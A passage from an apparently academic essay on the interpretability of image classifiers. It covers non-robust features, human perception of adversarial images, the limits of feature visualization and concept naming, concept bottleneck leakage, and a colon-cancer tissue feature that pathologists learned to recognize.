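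Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features exist and account for some adversarial examples, not all of them. This seems right, and both sets of experiments support it. An adversarial example on its own is therefore poor evidence of a hidden feature, because it may result from a flaw in a single network.

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to tell the cases apart. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much an adversarial change affected the copies' outputs. If the outputs change, the adversarial change probably involves a pattern in the data. If they don't, it exploits a quirk of the network under attack. Very small changes often exploited quirks, and larger ones mostly involved patterns in the data. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, 95.1 percent of ordinary adversarial pictures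 kept their wrong label, while 85.7 percent of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the right one.

By these standards, many jammed photographs look more like quirks than shared features. A third of them drop out of the set when they are cropped slightly, and other network designs mostly jam on different photographs.

### Do other training methods find them?

The experiments so far used classifiers that learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn from pictures without labels. They tried three such methods. One learns to recognize two altered versions of the same picture, one fills in missing patches, and one removes added noise. After training each network on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, they added a final weighted sum,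 trained it to predict labels, and calculated

relative usefulness = accuracy after training on these pictures ÷ accuracy after training on normal pictures

Li and colleagues scored each feature by its lowest result among the four methods, which included ordinary training with labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original tests with labels alone, the scores were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial changes also carried over well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, and not "truly useful".

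The result shows that these features are less general than visible ones, but the conclusion goes further than that. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label, so the pattern could be in the photographs and predict the label even if the network loses it. The score also depends on the worst of four methods, and even a score of 0.307 could be above chance. If normal pictures gave 90 percent accuracy, it would mean about 28 percent, compared with 10 percent from guessing.

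### Can people see them after all?

Mann relied partly on an experiment with adversarial images to answer the worry that classifiers use features too foreign for people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the label a classifier had given to strange pictures. In the first of eight experiments, about 200 people saw 48 synthetic patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects, such as a golden blob labeled "bagel". They chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, and picked the network's label 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

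People also did better than chance when they chose between the network's first and second choices, when they saw all 48 labels at once, and when the pictures looked like television static. In the static experiment, they improved over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that practice might help people read such pictures. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen and each label belonged to one of them, so participants could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

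Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the agreement was much weaker than it sounded. In the experiment with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88 percent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. That figure included everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. By that method, 45 percent of people choosing labels at random would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on only 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Most of the agreement came from a few pictures, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

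The researchers then changed the wrong answers that people could choose from. One picture shows a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". That label is easy to guess when the alternatives are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all show a bright orange curve. Across ten pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time with random alternatives and 28.5 percent with similar ones. Guessing would give 25 percent. The network had chosen its label with more than 99 percent confidence from all 1,000 labels, including the alternatives.

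Dujmović and colleagues also generated new pictures that look like static. People matched them to the network's labels no more often than chance, and no single picture did reliably better. Pictures that fool many networks are the most likely to contain a shared pattern, but people did no better with pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. When the alternatives were similar, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

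Both groups mostly studied pictures with visible shapes, colors or noise, whereas the changes in the mislabeling experiment were invisible. In a famous example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a tiny change to every pixel. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it. They attribute this inability to the limits of eyesight and screens, and think it is little evidence of how people recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot explain most of the disagreement between people and networks, since networks also rely on things that people can see but ignore, such as color.

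If people cannot tell whether a pattern is present, the feature is not intelligible to them. For human transfer, it does not matter whether the limit lies in the eye or later in the brain. A slight influence on perception does not make a feature intelligible either. Dujmović and colleagues cite an experiment in which adversarial changes lowered people's accuracy by less than 10 percent when pictures were shown for about 70 milliseconds. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people. A change can influence someone's choice between "cat" and "dog" even if that person cannot say which pictures contain it.

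### Green, grue and lens flares

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the question of whether to trust a feature that predicts well but that people can't see to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but after that date the first predicts green emeralds and the second predicts blue ones.

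The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that this is no reason to dismiss the word, because which definitions need a date depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would define green as "grue before the date and bleen after it". He concluded that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched in their habits of description and prediction.

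W. V. Quine offered a better reason to trust the habit. He argued that people evolved to notice certain similarities because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Green things look alike to us and grue things don't, which is some evidence that green is the safer basis for prediction. But Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace this inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories make the best theories.

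Non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, since people don't notice them. Buckner argues that they might still be worth using. Some birds have a fourth type of color receptor and see strong contrasts in feathers that look dull to us. The contrasts are real, and anyone explaining the birds' mating displays would need to know about them.

But a pattern can also predict well without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner's example is lens flare. The bright spots in a photograph show where the light source is and how strong it is, but nothing in the scene has their shape, and a different lens would change them. He also describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else during his stay, so they perfectly predicted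 that he was in that forest, even though they were not a property of the forest. He calls such patterns artifacts because they come from the combination of a particular input and a particular method of recording or processing it.

Artifacts can predict labels on new pictures as well as real regularities do, so accuracy on test pictures doesn't distinguish them. The mislabeling experiment shows that non-robust features are more than noise in the training set, but it leaves open whether they are real regularities, like the birds' colors, or artifacts, like lens flare. Buckner suggests studying how such features arise, checking whether different methods find the same ones, and testing whether people can use them to change things in the world.

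*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples are artifacts of how networks store features. When many features crowd into one layer, they normally interfere with each other only a little, but an adversary can raise many of them at once so that the interference adds up to a large false activation. In tiny networks with 100 features and 20 units, those with more crowding were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the crowding. In ResNet-18, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests less crowding there too, but the researchers could not control the crowding directly.

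On this view, an adversarial change may be only an unusual combination of ordinary features. That could explain the mislabeling experiment if separately trained networks crowd their features in similar ways, because one network could then learn from another's interference. It doesn't explain as easily why adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network with less crowding can represent fewer features, so some of the lost features might have been visible to people.

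Networks of different designs respond to many of the same non-robust features, but these features lose most of their usefulness when networks are trained in other ways. Both lens flares and the birds' colors would behave much like this, since similar lenses produce similar flares and only some eyes can see the colors. The results of Li and colleagues therefore make the artifact reading somewhat more likely but do not establish it.

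The test of changing things in the world is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a photograph doesn't change its subject. Altering a non-robust feature in a picture of a dog changes the classifier's label but not the animal, just as painting a sparrow's breast red in a photograph doesn't make it a robin. A fairer test would change the subject and check whether the feature changes too. With tissue slides, for instance, one could photograph the same tissue with two scanners, and then different tissue with one scanner. A feature that changed with the scanner would be a recording artifact, while one that changed with the disease would be worth a pathologist's attention. The blurring and compression in the study by Mouton and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because blur destroys fine structure in the tissue as well as traces of the scanner.

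Their results bear on Quine's suggestion. A classifier that uses every predictive feature and one that relies mostly on robust features both do well until conditions change, as "green" and "grue" do until the date arrives. When conditions changed, the features closer to what people notice held up better in four of the five collections. This modestly supports trusting the inborn sense of similarity when conditions are likely to change, although the chest X-rays show that it can be wrong.

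Visible features can also mislead a classifier, as the birch bark shows, but a person who can spot the birch can predict where this will happen. People can't look for a non-robust feature, though they may still be able to learn which visible conditions, such as blur or heavy compression, make the classifier unreliable.

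## What explanations leave out to remain readable

An explanation made only of what people can see leaves out non-robust features, even if it describes everything else accurately. The form of an explanation also restricts what it can include, in ways that don't apply to the classifier. A picture has to look like something, a description has to use words its readers know, and both have to be simple enough to take in.

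### Making the picture look natural

A feature visualization is the result of a search for the picture with the highest activation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, writes the basic problem as

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the activation for a picture x, and "arg max" means the picture that makes it highest. Solving exactly this problem gives useless pictures. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and Schubert compare the result to an optical illusion for the network, full of noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x) that is higher for less natural pictures, multiplied by a weight λ:

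x* = arg max [a(x) − λ·R(x)]

The choice of λ can determine what the viewer sees. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature responds to reddish breasts and the search covers only three pictures.

| Picture | Activation | Penalty | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 | −18 |
| Patch of reddish feathers | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
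| Robin in a birch | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

With no penalty, the noise scores highest. With a penalty weight (λ) of 1, the patch of feathers scores highest, and it shows the feature well. With a weight of 3, a whole robin in a birch scores highest because it looks most like a photograph, even though the tree adds nothing to the activation. The patch scores highest only when λ is between about 0.67 and 1.25, and for a real feature nobody knows the right range in advance.

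The kind of penalty matters too. Penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, or blurring the picture a little at every step, suppresses noise, but also edges and other fine detail that the unit may respond to. For a high-low frequency detector, which needs fine texture on one side of the picture, these methods suppress half of the pattern the researcher wants to see. Another approach shifts, rotates or resizes the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

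The most realistic pictures come from a second network that has learned what photographs look like. But *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the classifier and which from the second network. With a strong enough penalty, the method becomes much like searching the dataset for the images that activate the feature most, with their accidental backgrounds.

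Even a well-chosen penalty yields a single picture, which may show only one aspect of a feature. One visualization in the article seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curved downward. Olah and Schubert then generated several pictures together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, and in one the edges curved upward, so the unit was apparently responding mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. Rewarding difference can also introduce irrelevant things, such as eyes, so the extra pictures need checking too.

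### Readable pictures of a classifier with unreadable features

Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that penalties that make pictures look natural also remove the faint patterns behind non-robust features. The readable picture therefore omits features that the classifier uses, while a picture made without the penalty may contain them but looks like noise. They conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to a classifier as long as it relies on non-robust features. On this view, getting both requires changing how the classifier learns.

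In a simple mathematical model, the best classifier weights each measurement by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, and a second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two predict the label equally well, but the classifier weights the second ten times as heavily. A heat map of the classifier's sensitivity to each measurement would show almost only the second, while a person comparing the classes would notice a difference ten times as large in the first.

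Adversarial training acts roughly as if it added the same amount of variance to every measurement. Adding 1 to both variances changes the classifier's weights to 0.5 and about 0.1. This change to the classifier makes the explanation more readable, because the heat map now emphasizes the difference that a person would see.

That change usually reduces accuracy, as it did on the medical images, but it doesn't have to. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which many different classifiers would be perfectly accurate. Ordinary training produces a fragile one, while adversarial training produces one that is robust and equally accurate.

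The argument is convincing for explanations that are meant to be complete, but less so for partial ones. A picture of a reddish breast can correctly show one thing the classifier uses while omitting others. A penalty may also remove patterns that have no connection with the label. According to *Feature Visualization*, part of the noise seems to come from the way many networks skip or merge neighboring positions, which creates checkerboard patterns during the search.

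### What a maximum can tell a viewer

A visualization might also mislead people about the features it shows. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it handles photographs. Few people will face this deception, so the paper's test of an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant.

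They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat does in every layer. For each layer, they ranked the units by how strongly each picture activated them, then measured how similar the rankings were for pairs of pictures. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

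In about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third. The network evidently classifies the visualizations correctly, but processes them differently from photographs in most of its layers.

Some of the shortfall may be harmless. Photographs of airplanes share skies and runways, so a visualization that leaves these out will score lower even if it shows the airplane correctly. Mann wants a good exemplar to omit such things. But this can hardly explain scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covered only units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class, so it is less clear how much the same problem affects visualizations of units in earlier layers.

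Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a perfect visualization. Suppose a person knows the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, and both values, and has to estimate the activation for a new picture. A guess halfway between the two values is never off by more than half the range. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly identifying which of the two values the new activation is closer to.

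The problem arises even for a weighted sum of two properties. Take these two features, where each property is 1 if present and 0 if not:

f = 0.9·breast + 0.1·birch

g = 0.1·breast + 0.9·birch

Both f and g are highest, at 1, for a picture of a robin in a birch and lowest, at 0, for a picture with neither. Perfect visualizations of the two could therefore be identical, even though a picture of a robin on a lawn gives 0.9 for f and 0.1 for g.

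The proof concerns guarantees, so visualizations can still be useful in practice. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw them chose the right photograph much more often than they would have by guessing. But the proof does rule out relying on a visualization alone to know when to trust it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it, and always combining them with other methods.

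### Names from a fixed list

A description in words avoids some of these problems, but someone has to write it. Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues, automates this using pictures in which the region belonging to each concept, such as "airplane" or "grass", is already marked. For each unit, it scores how much the regions of high activation overlap the marked ones (shared area divided by total area), and names the unit after the concept with the highest score. The score only has to exceed 0.04, so a unit can be named after a concept with an overlap of only about 4 percent.

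*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a network that learned to classify scenes. The training labels named only scenes, but one of the network's units matched "airplane", a concept that helps to recognize airfields and hangars.

Räz points out that the method can't find a concept that is missing from its list. The best match may be only "the best of a bad lot", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Letting people inspect the regions instead would remove this limit, but the regions would be as ambiguous as those in a heat map. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A picture of a shiny tube that isn't an airplane might help someone choose between these descriptions, but a longer list of names doesn't.

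The name a unit gets also depends on the probe dataset, the labeled pictures the researcher uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units they named with Network Dissection, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One unit was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. The name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff in the other, which suggests that most of these units were not polysemantic (responsive to several distinct concepts).

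The same thing happened with explanations of labels. These explanations imitated the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of concepts, fitted with a penalty that favored using few concepts. The most important concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k pictures. Dogs probably just happened to go with that label in Pascal, and the method had no better concept to choose, since it is hard to believe that the classifier looks for dogs to recognize corn fields.

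TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction in the network's activations, gave a similar result. The directions for the same concept from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions still detected their concepts fairly well. Both can be true because a layer with hundreds of units can have many directions that detect ceilings. A researcher who finds one of them therefore can't assume the classifier uses it.

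Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing a probe dataset similar to the classifier's training data. That would remove some accidental matches, but few large datasets have labeled concepts, and any accidental matches in the training data would remain.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because it has a toilet and a shower" seems to assume that toilets are easier for the classifier to detect than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of an ordinary network. They scored concepts and classes with the same precision measure, which adjusts for how rare each one is.

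The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. Bathrooms scored 43.3 percent, while the five concepts most important for explaining them ranged from 39.9 percent for toilets to 9.6 percent for screen doors. The researchers argue that an explanation can be correct only if the concepts it uses are easy to learn.

That requirement seems too strict. A classifier can combine many weak clues into a reliable answer, as in the example with 10,000 almost useless pixels. It might recognize a bathroom from faint evidence of a toilet, a shower and a countertop, even if it couldn't reliably detect any one of them. The comparison also favors the classes, because all the scene classifier's layers were trained to recognize them, while the concept detectors could only reweight activations from a network trained on another task. The result is still a good reason to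 ask for further evidence, such as whether editing the toilet out of the picture changes the label.

### Building the words into the classifier

A concept bottleneck model avoids having to find the right names afterward. It first turns the image into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and then computes the label from those scores alone:

concept scores = g(image)

label = h(concept scores)

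For birds, the list of named features might include "reddish breast" and "curved beak". Everything that affects the label has to pass through the scores for the named features, so the explanation looks complete. A person can also correct an obviously wrong score and see how the label changes.

However, the scores are usually graded, and a graded score can carry information about things other than its concept, which is called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "reddish breast", but birches also help to predict which training pictures are labeled "robin". The first stage could give a red-breasted bird a score of 0.9 in a birch and 0.8 on a lawn. If the second stage outputs "robin" only above 0.85, the birch affects the label even though it isn't a listed concept. Both scores are correctly high for a bird with a reddish breast, so checking the accuracy of the concept scores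 would not reveal the problem.

A person who sees the reddish breast in the lawn photograph will wrongly expect the label "robin". Correcting a score is also misleading. Raising the breast score from 0.8 to 1, because the breast is plainly there, changes the label to "robin". This suggests that the classifier gave a different label because it failed to detect the breast fully, when the actual reason was that the photograph had no tree.

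Training both stages together can make the breast score carry information about the birch, because this improves the labels while making the score only slightly less accurate for the breast itself. Training the first stage separately removes this cause of leakage, but leakage can still occur. The breast may be easier to detect against a white trunk, in which case the score would still rise when a birch is present.

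Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage would block the leak in this example. The classifier might then make more mistakes, since the named concepts may not be enough to determine the label. Comparing its accuracy with graded and rounded scores roughly shows how much the gradations matter. Leakage doesn't account for all of the difference, because a score of 0.6 can also reflect real doubt about whether a breast is reddish. A more direct check would be to change the background but not the breast and see whether the score changes.

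In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the bird concepts commonly used in bottleneck models had a median score of 2.3 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for the bird species. If a model labels species accurately even though its named concepts are that hard to detect, its concept scores may well contain other information. The test did not examine a bottleneck model's own scores, so it gives a reason to look for leakage but does not measure it.

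### Coining new words

If existing words don't fit, people could invent new ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes doing this systematically, both for machine concepts people need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar name encourages people to see what they expect. The researcher who found nine robins and named her feature a robin detector might have kept looking if she had called it something else. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

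A useful word also can't be too specific or too general. People would almost never need a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys very little. Words that stay in use tend to fall in between, and people can combine them with other words, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to convey anything, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They disagree with the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. They expect the gap to widen once models exceed human abilities, and add that people will probably never be able to reason about adversarial examples.

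For image classifiers, a new word can help with a feature that people can see but have no name for, though it can't make a non-robust feature visible. "High-low frequency detector" is already such a term, but it works best alongside pictures.

The evidence so far comes from language models, and most of it concerns teaching words to the model. Hewitt and colleagues trained new word representations for human notions of response length and diversity, without changing the rest of the model, and used them in prompts to control its answers. They also trained one for responses the model rates as good, which is closer to what someone explaining a classifier would need. These results don't show whether people can learn the many words that a classifier with thousands of visual features would require.

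### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection draws on 1,197 concepts, and the standard concept bottleneck model for birds uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle in a study with 125 participants. Some participants got explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which of these were present in a new image. As they marked concepts, the screen updated a score for each of four possible classes. Others saw ten example images for each class instead. The table shows the share of the concepts in the image that people found, the median time per image, and how often the class predicted from the explanation matched the classifier's label.

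| Explanation | Concepts found (%) | Seconds per image | Label predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

People missed more concepts as the list grew, even though they spent more time on it. With concepts, participants marked the ones they saw, and the computer weighed them and predicted the highest-scoring class. The researchers used only images for which correctly marked concepts would give the classifier's label, so perfect recognition would have scored 100 percent. Mistakes in spotting concepts lowered the score by about 35 points. Most earlier experiments on predicting labels could not separate these mistakes from mistakes in weighing the features.

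People evidently don't always spot a property just because they have a name for it. The concepts gave little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. The difference of less than five points means little because individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. This limit comes mostly from what people said they preferred. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, and could see how often each one matched the classifier, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent chose 64. In the first part of the study, nobody had to use more than 32 concepts, and predictions were about as good with 32 as with 8. The study shows that long lists are slow to use and unpopular, but not that predictions get much worse beyond a certain length.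 The researchers acknowledge that someone looking for a fault in a classifier might accept a longer list.

### Measuring the trade-off

If readability and faithfulness conflict, it would help to know how much of one people have to give up for the other. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, built a method with an adjustable balance. A second network, the decoder, turns the activations in one layer of a classifier back into a picture. Training minimizes

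(1 − α) · (squared difference from the original picture) + α · (classifier's error on the rebuilt picture)

When α is 0, the decoder is trained only to reproduce the original, and when α is 1, it is trained only to make the classifier give the correct label, whatever the picture looks like.

They used a rebuilt picture's closeness to the original as a measure of how easy it was to understand. To estimate how faithful the rebuilt pictures were to the first classifier, they trained a new classifier on them and measured its accuracy. They reasoned that pictures that preserve what the first classifier uses should be good for learning the same task. The table gives the results for two kinds of network.

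| α | VGG: difference from original | VGG: accuracy (%) | ResNet: difference from original | ResNet: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 88.2 | 12.2 | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 90.1 | 13.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 90.3 | 34.5 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 285.5 | 90.3 | 416.5 | 91.2 |

The two goals conflict, but only slightly at first. For VGG, raising α from 0 to 0.9 made the pictures 11 percent less like the originals and improved accuracy by 1.9 points. Raising it to 1 added another 0.2 points, but made the difference from the originals 34 times larger and left pictures that people could not recognize. Some loss of variety was visible before α reached 1. For example, handbag handles had many shapes when α was near 0 but looked much alike at higher values.

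Both measures are only proxies. An untouched copy of the original would get a perfect score for readability but explain nothing. The accuracy measure can also mislead, because the second term rewards the *correct* label even when the classifier gets the picture wrong. A decoder that trains against a classifier could also add faint patterns that push the classifier toward the correct label, much like those in the altered pictures from the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. A new classifier could learn from those patterns while a person sees no difference, so higher accuracy might come from what the decoder added rather than from a more faithful picture.

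Schneider and Vlachos have a good way to tell the classifier's contribution from the decoder's. They train a reference network of the same design just to copy pictures, then compare its copies with the pictures decoded from the classifier. Only differences between the two are evidence about the classifier, so blur that appears in both does not count. A similar comparison could help with feature visualizations that use a second network to look natural.

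### When a simplification misleads

Some critics reject simplified explanations altogether. They often criticize LIME, which approximates a classifier's behavior around one image with a simple weighted sum. The sum works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different label, so they consider it a rationalization, a plausible story that may have little to do with how the network produced its label.

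In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding. If the simple model always matched the classifier, people could use it instead of the classifier. Scientific models also misrepresent things on purpose. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet students understand gases better after learning it.

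Fleisher names three signs that a distortion is a helpful idealization and not just an error. It makes the model simple enough to understand, it shows that some factors make no difference, and it sets some real causes aside so that people can focus on others. He thinks LIME can show these signs when it works well. Olah and Schubert likewise describe visualizations as "idealized examples".

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a simplification can be false and still acceptable, but she wants to test each one. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modelers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modelers later removed it. Sullivan applies Strevens's standard that a model may distort only what makes no difference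 to the outcome. She finds that leading methods for ranking features often fail this standard, as do methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

The invented robin classifier shows how the standard works. In the version with a weight of 3 for the breast, 1 for the birch and a bias of −2, the birch changes the score but never the label. An explanation of the labels that mentions only the reddish breast leaves out the birch's effect on the score, but its readers will still predict every label correctly.

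If the bias is −3.5 instead, a robin scores −0.5 on a lawn and 0.5 in a birch, so the classifier labels it "robin" only when the tree is there. The same short explanation then misleads people about every robin on a lawn.

Even with the original bias, the birch can be safely left out only when the breast is clearly visible. If breast activations are graded and a faint breast counts as 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The total is then −0.5 without a birch and 0.5 with one, so the birch matters. A short explanation should mention this limit. The gas law also has limits, since it fails at high pressure, but physicists know what they are. People who look at nine pictures or a heat map usually don't know where the explanation stops working.

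This makes the comparison with science less reassuring than Fleisher suggests. Sullivan cites a test in which the best of several feature-ranking methods came close to 85 percent agreement with the classifier. The seriousness of the other 15 percent depends partly on which images the mismatches occur in. If they are all in photographs taken at night, a warning can cover them, but if they are scattered among ordinary pictures, people wouldn't know which ones to doubt even with a warning.

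Fleisher allows a model to leave out some causes that affect the outcome in order to focus on others, but the strict standard Sullivan chose does not. Non-robust features are such causes, at least in pictures where removing them changes the label. A doctor might still benefit from an explanation of how a classifier uses visible anatomy, as long as the doctor knows that the classifier also uses other patterns.

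An omission becomes a misrepresentation when it leads people to expect the wrong activation or label for images they are likely to see, and nothing warns them. This depends on how the explanation is used as well as what it shows. A picture of a reddish breast may be good enough for sorting clear photographs of garden birds but mislead people using the same classifier in a wood full of birches. Developers can test for this by asking people to predict the results for images from the place where they will use the explanation, including some that contain the omitted feature or the one shown, but not both.

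## Teaching people features found by classifiers

Someone who can't spot a feature in a new image may be able to after practice. Beginners in pathology see little more than pink and purple blotches in a tissue slide, but with training they learn to grade a tumor from it. Most experiments on explanations last only minutes, so they may underestimate how many features people can learn to understand. Practice probably won't help with features that people can't see, but it may help with visible features they haven't noticed.

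A lesson can succeed by helping the learner recognize the feature, predict the true label better, or predict the classifier's label better. A lesson that does one of these may not do the others. For example, one version of the invented robin classifier relies on birch bark. Someone who learns its birch feature can find birches in new photographs and foresee the classifier's mistakes, but will get worse at identifying robins if they take a birch as a sign of one.

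### A pattern in colon cancer

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on tissue slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer. The labels recorded only the patients' survival, so the network had to learn which tissue patterns predicted it. The network gave each patient a risk score. Its AUC, which is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the cancer within five years has a higher score than one who didn't, was 0.70 and 0.69 on two groups of new patients. Guessing gives 0.5.

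Known clinical facts, such as the depth and grade of the tumor, accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in the scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers used a second network, which measures how similar two pictures look, to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups. They then calculated how much of each patient's tissue fell into each group. These amounts accounted for 73 percent of the variation in one set of patients and 80 percent in the other.

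The group of patches most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumor cells next to fat, a pattern Wulczyn and colleagues named the tumor adipose feature. When the first network scored patches individually, this group averaged 2.76 and the next-highest group averaged 0.97. The amount of the feature alone predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two sets of patients, almost matching the whole network in the second set. It also predicted survival among tumors in the same depth category, which suggests it is more than a sign that the tumor had grown deep enough to reach fat, something doctors already record.

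The feature comes from the second network's groups, not from the network that predicts survival. The high patch scores show that the survival network responds to something in those patches, but perhaps not to exactly what a person sees there. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, a similar study, cautions that such groups may mix several tissue patterns, so that no precise definition fits every patch. Grouping can also pick up flaws in the images. One of the ten groups that best accounted for the risk scores was linked to low risk and included out-of-focus areas, which would be a poor sign to teach.

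Wulczyn and colleagues then tested recognition, the first outcome, by asking five people whether the feature was present in each of 200 patches. The two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the time, and the three non-pathologists were right 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 percent of the time. Five people are too few to compare the groups, but people evidently didn't need years of experience with tissue to recognize the feature. However, the feature was unusually distinctive, so these results don't show that people could learn the other 199 groups as easily.

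### From patches to patients

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists searched all of each patient's slides for the feature under a microscope, which is harder than judging cropped patches. The slides came from 258 patients at a hospital in Italy, whereas the first study used slides from Austria. The pathologists, who had 8 and 12 years of experience with this kind of tissue, first studied and discussed example patches, looked at the feature at several magnifications, and practiced on other cases to align their scoring. Each then scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

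They gave the same score in 72 percent of cases. On the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90 percent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report κ, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

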